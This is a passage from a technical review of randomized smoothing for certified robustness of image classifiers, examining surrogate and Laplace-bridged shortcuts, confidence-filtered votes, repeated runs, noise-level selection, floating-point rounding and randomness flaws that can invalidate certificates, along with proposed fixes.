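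The calibration sets in these experiments are too small for the usual level of 0.001. Splitting it equally between β and γ would require at least 1,999 calibration images, but Park and colleagues use a tenth of the test set, or 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. Even with enough images, d would be close to the largest excess among them.

The offset d also caps the radius. Since q cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − d), which is 2.33σ for d = 0.01 and 1.64σ for d = 0.05. Park and colleagues evaluate radii only up to 0.7σ on CIFAR-10 and 0.875σ on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so their results do not show how much accuracy RRISE loses at larger radii.

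RRISE has a weaker guarantee than ProxC against attacks, because its calibration covers only inputs from the same source as the calibration images and makes no allowance for perturbations. The surrogate is an ordinary network that takes the input without noise, so an attacker can search for a perturbation that makes it confidently wrong. The system would then return a wrong class with a large radius. The original image's certificate would not prevent this, because it guarantees g's answer near that image, not the surrogate's. RRISE therefore seems better suited to estimating the robustness of many ordinary inputs than to defending a system under attack.

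### Predicted counts without a correction

*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) had already trained a surrogate on vote shares, but without an offset. Its procedure first runs PREDICT, usually with 100 copies, to find g's class, and abstains if the surrogate's top class is different. Otherwise it multiplies the surrogate's predicted share by a nominal sample size N, such as 100,000, and computes an ordinary lower confidence bound from the result as if N votes had been taken.

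That bound accounts for sampling error in N draws, but the procedure never makes those draws, and the bound does not account for error in the prediction. If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.99 when p_A is 0.95, the procedure returns a radius of 1.145 at σ = 0.5, while the true p_A justifies only 0.82. Entering 10 million for N would raise the radius to 1.161 without any further runs. PREDICT makes the class reliable, but not the radius.

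Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate can overestimate or underestimate the radius. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the surrogate's average certified radius was 5 to 10 per cent below that of sampling, but many individual radii could still be too high.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* gives some indication of how many radii Accelerated Smoothing overstates. In its CIFAR-10 comparison at σ = 0.5, with noise-trained networks, Accelerated Smoothing certifies 30.4 per cent of images correctly at radius 1.0, and ordinary sampling with 100,000 copies certifies 21.8 per cent. If both rows use the same base classifier, at least 8.6 per cent of the images got a radius of 1.0 or more from the surrogate and a smaller one from sampling. Sampling error could lower a radius of this size by only about 0.01, so nearly all of these radii must be overstated.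 On ImageNet the gap at the same radius was only 0.2 points, which may mean that the surrogate overstated fewer radii or that understated radii offset more of the overstated ones.

Adding RRISE's offset to the older surrogate, Accelerated Smoothing, gives it a marginal guarantee but does not make it accurate. When Park and colleagues added the offset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 17.8 per cent, about half of what sampling achieved. They attribute this to the training loss. Vote shares from a finite sample contain random error, which averages out in the gradients of RRISE's cross-entropy loss but not in those of Accelerated Smoothing's Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is not linear in the vote shares. This explanation is plausible, but the two surrogates also differ in how much of the network they train and whether they start from f.

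The reported speed-up is also uncertain. Bhardwaj and colleagues report it as nearly 600-fold in their abstract and about 600 per cent in the text. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, their method was about 25 times faster than sampling on CIFAR-10 and 20 times faster on ImageNet. Preparing the CIFAR-10 training data took 180 to 190 hours, about as long as certifying 58,000 images by sampling at their timings.

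### Replacing the noisy runs with a formula

Laplace-bridged smoothing needs neither a surrogate nor noisy runs of the network. It approximates how noise in the image changes the network's raw class scores, and then samples from the approximation:

1. Run the network once on the clean image. Compute how its internal features respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
2. Assume that the features respond to the full noise in the same proportion. The class scores then approximately follow a normal distribution, whose mean and variance come from a formula. The variance also includes an allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
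3. Convert this normal distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the "Laplace bridge".
4. Draw 100,000 sets of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often "cat" has the highest one. Compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius from the count.

The remaining sampling is fast because each draw is a list of ten numbers for CIFAR-10 instead of a run of the network. On an A100, certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, 14 and 11 times faster than ordinary sampling. The speedup was larger on small devices, up to 494 times on the Raspberry Pi 4, where an image took 1.4 seconds.

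*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* describes its certificates as statistically sound, but they depend on approximations whose error is not included in the radius. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the Dirichlet distribution's probability for "cat", not to p_A. A theorem limits the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the one it replaces, but only when the variance of the scores is small, and with a constant that the procedure does not compute. The theorem does not cover the error in step 2. The assumption of a proportional response is reasonable for small changes, but the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 is not small, with a length of about 28.

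The radius does not hold for Laplace-bridged smoothing's own predictions either. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires the same base classifier at every point around x, but this method builds a new approximation at each input, so its probability for a class can change faster between neighbouring inputs than the theorem allows.

The paper's own results suggest that the error is very large. It tests CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5.

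| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, 100,000 copies | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

Ordinary sampling measures p_A directly, and with 100,000 copies its error is at most about half a percentage point. When p_A was measured this way, no correctly classified image in the test reached the 0.977 that a radius of 1.0 requires. If both methods used the same network, the 75.2 per cent of images were certified for a property that g does not have, and the gap is not the improvement in certified accuracy that the paper presents it as.

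The effect of training with noise is a further sign of this. It raises ordinary certified accuracy at radius zero from 8.4 to 63.4 per cent, but slightly lowers the accuracy that Laplace-bridged smoothing reports. The paper attributes this drop to noise training bringing the class scores closer together, which makes the approximation more conservative. A simpler explanation is that the method mostly measures how confident the network is on the clean image. Running f on a hundred real noisy copies would expose the problem for most of these images, with a thousandth of the computation needed for full certification.

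## Mistakes and hidden assumptions that void the guarantee

A certificate can be invalid even when it is computed from 100,000 runs of the network. The proof for CERTIFY holds only if the noisy copies are independent draws from the stated noise, the votes estimate the probability in the radius formula, and the user fixed the test before seeing any results. Reusing the selection votes, or recomputing an ordinary bound as the sample grows, violates the last condition. Other mistakes are harder to notice because the program runs normally and returns a plausible radius.

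### Dividing by the votes that remain

To exclude votes on noisy copies where the network is only guessing, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, count a vote on an image only if the network's highest softmax score is above 0.9. They call this filter a "free lunch" because it needs no retraining and very little extra time. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, they report that it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.0 to 67.1 per cent.

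*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the filtered method's certificates use the wrong probability. The radius formula requires the joint probability that a noisy copy is kept and classified as "cat", but the filtered method uses the conditional probability that a kept copy is classified as "cat". A perturbation can change the joint probability only at a limited rate, because the copies that are kept and classified as "cat" fill a fixed region of the input space. It can change the conditional probability much faster, because it also changes how many copies the filter keeps.

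Their counterexample has an input that is a single number. Here is a version with rounder figures. Let σ be 1, and suppose f returns "cat" below zero and "fox" above it, while the filter discards every noisy copy between −2 and 2. For an input of −0.5, the noisy copies divide as follows:

- 6.68 per cent fall below −2 and count as "cat",
- 0.62 per cent fall above 2 and count as "fox", and
- 92.70 per cent fall in between and do not count.

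"Cat" gets 91.5 per cent of the kept votes, which would certify a radius of 1.37. But the two classes tie at zero, so the answer changes at a distance of only 0.5. More samples would not help, because the 91.5 per cent share is correct. If the discarded band were wider and the input closer to zero, the share could stay the same while the distance became arbitrarily small. Khilji and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the filter, the shares of the kept votes guarantee no radius.

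### Counting discarded votes as a class

The remedy is to count the discarded votes as a separate class, so that they stay in the total n. The filtered classifier never returns this class, so it cannot be the runner-up to "cat". The two-probability formula then gives the certified radius, with the joint probabilities s_A and s_B of the top class and the runner-up in place of p_A and p_B. In the example, the radius is 0.5 × (−1.5 + 2.5) = 0.5, which equals the distance to the tie. If 10,000 noisy copies divide in the same proportions and each bound uses α/2, with α = 0.001, the radius is about 0.40. With the simple formula, the procedure would abstain, because s_A is far below one half.

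The filtered classifier and the number of network runs stay the same, but the user has to fix the number of copies drawn in advance. Sampling until, say, 1,000 votes pass the filter would make the total number of copies random, and the ordinary binomial bound would no longer apply.

### Recertifying the released model

Khilji and colleagues traced the error in the code that Lai and colleagues released. The code removes low-confidence predictions, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound with n set to the number of remaining votes, and puts that bound into the simple radius formula. The bound is valid for the conditional probability, but the formula needs the joint probability. The paper by Lai and colleagues has the same mismatch, since its theorem uses conditional probabilities while its proof uses joint events.

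They then ran the released ResNet-110 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of 2,021 similar images. They used 100 selection copies and 10,000 estimation copies per image, with α = 0.001. The table gives the share of images correctly classified with a radius above the stated value. The first row is not a true certified accuracy, because its radii are unsupported.

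| Calculation | CIFAR-10, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.7 | CIFAR-10.1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released method | 68.4% | 60.1% | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Same filter, discarded votes counted | 51.5% | 32.0% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 55.3% | 39.2% | 24.0% | 23.9% |

With a sound certificate, the filter makes the results worse. It discards about half the votes on CIFAR-10 and almost two thirds on CIFAR-10.1, which lowers the joint probability of the top class. Khilji and colleagues compared nine confidence thresholds on 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 images and found that zero, meaning no filter, worked best. This result held on the other 9,000 images.

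The rerun does not reproduce the 67.1 per cent that Lai and colleagues published for radius 0.5. The released code draws different random noise on each run, so nobody can repeat the original run exactly. Different noise alone would hardly change a result on thousands of images by seven percentage points, so the two evaluations probably differ in some other way.

An unsupported radius may still be true, so Khilji and colleagues also searched for perturbations that prove it false. They picked 128 images from CIFAR-10.1 without looking at the model's answers, and the released method gave 107 a positive radius. For 12 of these, the search found a perturbation inside the radius that changed the filtered classifier's answer. In one case, "horse" led by 95 per cent of the kept votes and the radius was at least 0.474, but a perturbation of length 0.467 changed the answer to "deer". They confirmed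 all 12 with 250,000 fresh copies of both the original and the perturbed image, which rules out an unlucky sample. At α = 0.001, one would expect about 0.1 false certificates among 107 images. More than 12 of the certificates could be false, because the search can miss perturbations.

The released calculation would be valid if the kept region were convex, meaning that it contained the straight line between any two of its points. The region kept by a neural network's confidence filter isn't guaranteed to be convex. Khilji and colleagues also built a simpler filter whose kept region isn't convex, but for which they could prove a limit on how widely the kept copies spread. This limit let them compute a valid certificate from the conditional probabilities. On 2,000 images at radius 0.2, this method certified 892 correctly, compared with 725 when using joint probabilities, but ordinary smoothing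 without a filter certified 948.

*AuditVotes* is mainly about classifiers for graphs, such as networks of linked documents, and this audit covers only the extension to images.

### Running CERTIFY until it succeeds

If CERTIFY abstains or returns a disappointing radius, a user can simply run it again with new noise. Each run is valid by itself, but keeping the best of k runs gives k chances of a false certificate. For independent runs, the failure probability can be as high as

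1 − (1 − α)^k

which is just below kα when kα is small. At α = 0.001 this is 1 per cent for ten runs, 9.5 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. A published certificate does not show how many attempts came before it.

The same limit applies when someone evaluates a whole test set with ten random seeds and publishes the best result. The procedure would then allow up to 100 false certificates in 10,000 images instead of ten.

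One remedy is to fix the number of attempts k beforehand and run each at α/k. This reduces the radius only slightly. In the cat example with 99,000 votes out of 100,000 and σ = 0.5, allowing for ten attempts lowers the radius from 1.145 to 1.141. Separate attempts still waste votes, so a user who expects to need more samples is better off using a confidence sequence from the start and adding to the same count.

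### Keeping the best noise level

Trying σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on an image and keeping the largest radius gives three chances of error. Using α/3 for each attempt would fix this. But even if every probability were known exactly, a perturbation could change which σ is chosen, and the answer would then come from a different smoothed classifier, which the radius doesn't cover. Tuning a softmax temperature for each image causes the same problem.

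Suppose a network smoothed with σ = 0.25 certifies "cat" to a radius of 0.6, while a separately trained network smoothed with σ = 1 certifies "fox" to a radius of 0.4. The user returns the class with the larger radius, "cat", and reports 0.6. A perturbation of length d can lower the first radius and raise the second by at most d each. If d is slightly above 0.1, "fox" can have the larger radius, so the user's answer can change at about a sixth of the reported distance.

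*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* states the general rule that the original input and its perturbed neighbour must use the same noise distribution. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, had already found that earlier methods for choosing the noise per input lacked formal guarantees, so their certificates were unjustified. Using separate validation images to choose one σ for the whole system avoids both problems.

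### Certifying the choice as well

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* lets the noise level vary between inputs and certifies the choice of noise level too. It uses two smoothed classifiers:

1. The first has a fixed noise level of its own. Its "classes" are the possible values of σ, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. CERTIFY runs at α/2 and returns a value of σ with a radius R_σ within which that choice cannot change.
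2. The second classifies the image using the chosen σ. CERTIFY again runs at α/2 and returns a class with a radius R_c.
3. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

A perturbation smaller than both R_σ and R_c leaves σ unchanged, so the same second classifier handles the perturbed image, and its certificate guarantees the class. If R_σ is 0.5 and R_c is 0.7, the system can certify a radius of only 0.5, because a larger perturbation might make it switch to another noise level.

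The two failure probabilities add up to at most α, which bounds the chance of any failure even if the failures are dependent, so the two runs can share noise. The paper also provides its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check would probably have exposed the mismatch in the AuditVotes theorem, though not a mistake in code that implements a correct theorem.

The sound certificate reduces accuracy as well as taking more time. On ImageNet, the tuned dual system with 10,000 copies certifies 48.0 per cent of images correctly at radius 1.0 and 17.0 per cent at radius 2.0. The denoising pipeline with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies 52 per cent at radius 1.0, but radius 2.0 is above its cap. The dual system therefore extends the range of radii that one classifier can certify, but a fixed noise level can still be better at moderate radii.

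### Rounding leaves a trace

The AuditVotes error affects a released model, whereas in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2022) deliberately constructed the best-known failure caused by computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding noise to a pixel value rounds off the last digits of the result. How much is lost depends on the pixel value, so the noisy copy can retain some information about the original.

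One counterexample uses a base classifier that tries to detect whether its input x was made by adding noise to a = 210/255, or about 0.82. It computes (x − a) + a and returns class 1 if the result equals x exactly. The two are always equal in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding can make them differ. With σ = 0.5, practically all of 100,000 noisy copies of a pass the test, but only 46 per cent of the noisy copies of zero do. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at a and class 0 at zero. Yet the standard procedure certifies a radius around a of 1.26 with Hoeffding's bound and 1.9 with Clopper–Pearson, and both radii are large enough to include zero.

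The radius theorem relies on overlap between the noise distributions around two nearby inputs, and rounding can destroy most of that overlap. The loss compounds over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical image has a neighbour, differing by at most 2/255 in any value, with only about a two in ten million chance of being able to produce the same noisy copy. They used this to build a two-class classifier that the standard procedure certifies as 100 per cent accurate at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

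### Drawing the noisy pixels directly

The fix defines a new base classifier that first rounds each noisy value to a whole pixel level and then runs f. Because only a limited number of levels are possible, a program can compute the probability of each one in high-precision arithmetic and draw the level directly with random 64-bit integers, without ever adding noise to the image. The chance that any value in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images differs from an exact draw is below 0.000004. For the counterexample, this procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches zero.

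Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure. The times were this close because the noise was drawn once and reused for every image. With fresh noise for each image, certification took 31.7 seconds. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, fresh noise raised the time from 8.65 to 129 seconds, though a faster sampler could reduce the increase.

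If the same noise is reused across images, each certificate remains valid at level α, but the failures are no longer independent, so false certificates may come in clusters. Cohen and colleagues' correction for a whole test set assumes independence, so it does not apply here. A live system needs fresh noise for each query, because an attacker could learn the reused noise.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the certified accuracies of the standard and sound procedures never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. Voráček and Hein found no ordinary network that rounding affects much, but they point out that a dishonest developer could exploit rounding to fake certificates on a known test set. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also attacks robustness certificates through rounding errors, but it does not compare how often its attacks on smoothing succeed with the failure probability that smoothing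 already allows. The sound procedure is worth using for any certificate that a regulator or customer relies on, and is less urgent for comparing trained networks in research.

### Where the randomness comes from

Like rounding, a compromised random number generator can make the noise differ from the stated distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, show that an attacker can use this to falsify certificates, making a classifier look more or less robust than it is, and that standard tests of randomness may not detect the attack. They demonstrate the attack but do not report tampering in real systems. The Clopper–Pearson bound is computed only from the votes, so no choice of α protects against this attack.

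Even with good noise, the guarantee can fail if the network's output depends on earlier inputs. Voráček and Hein give the extreme example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards, so the early votes are no evidence of later answers. A milder version could happen by accident if a developer leaves a network in training mode, where some common layers adjust each image's result according to the other images in the batch. The votes would then depend on one another, and the count would no longer be binomial. Anyone relying on the certificates can check for such problems by repeating the certification with a trusted generator and the network in the mode the deployed system uses.
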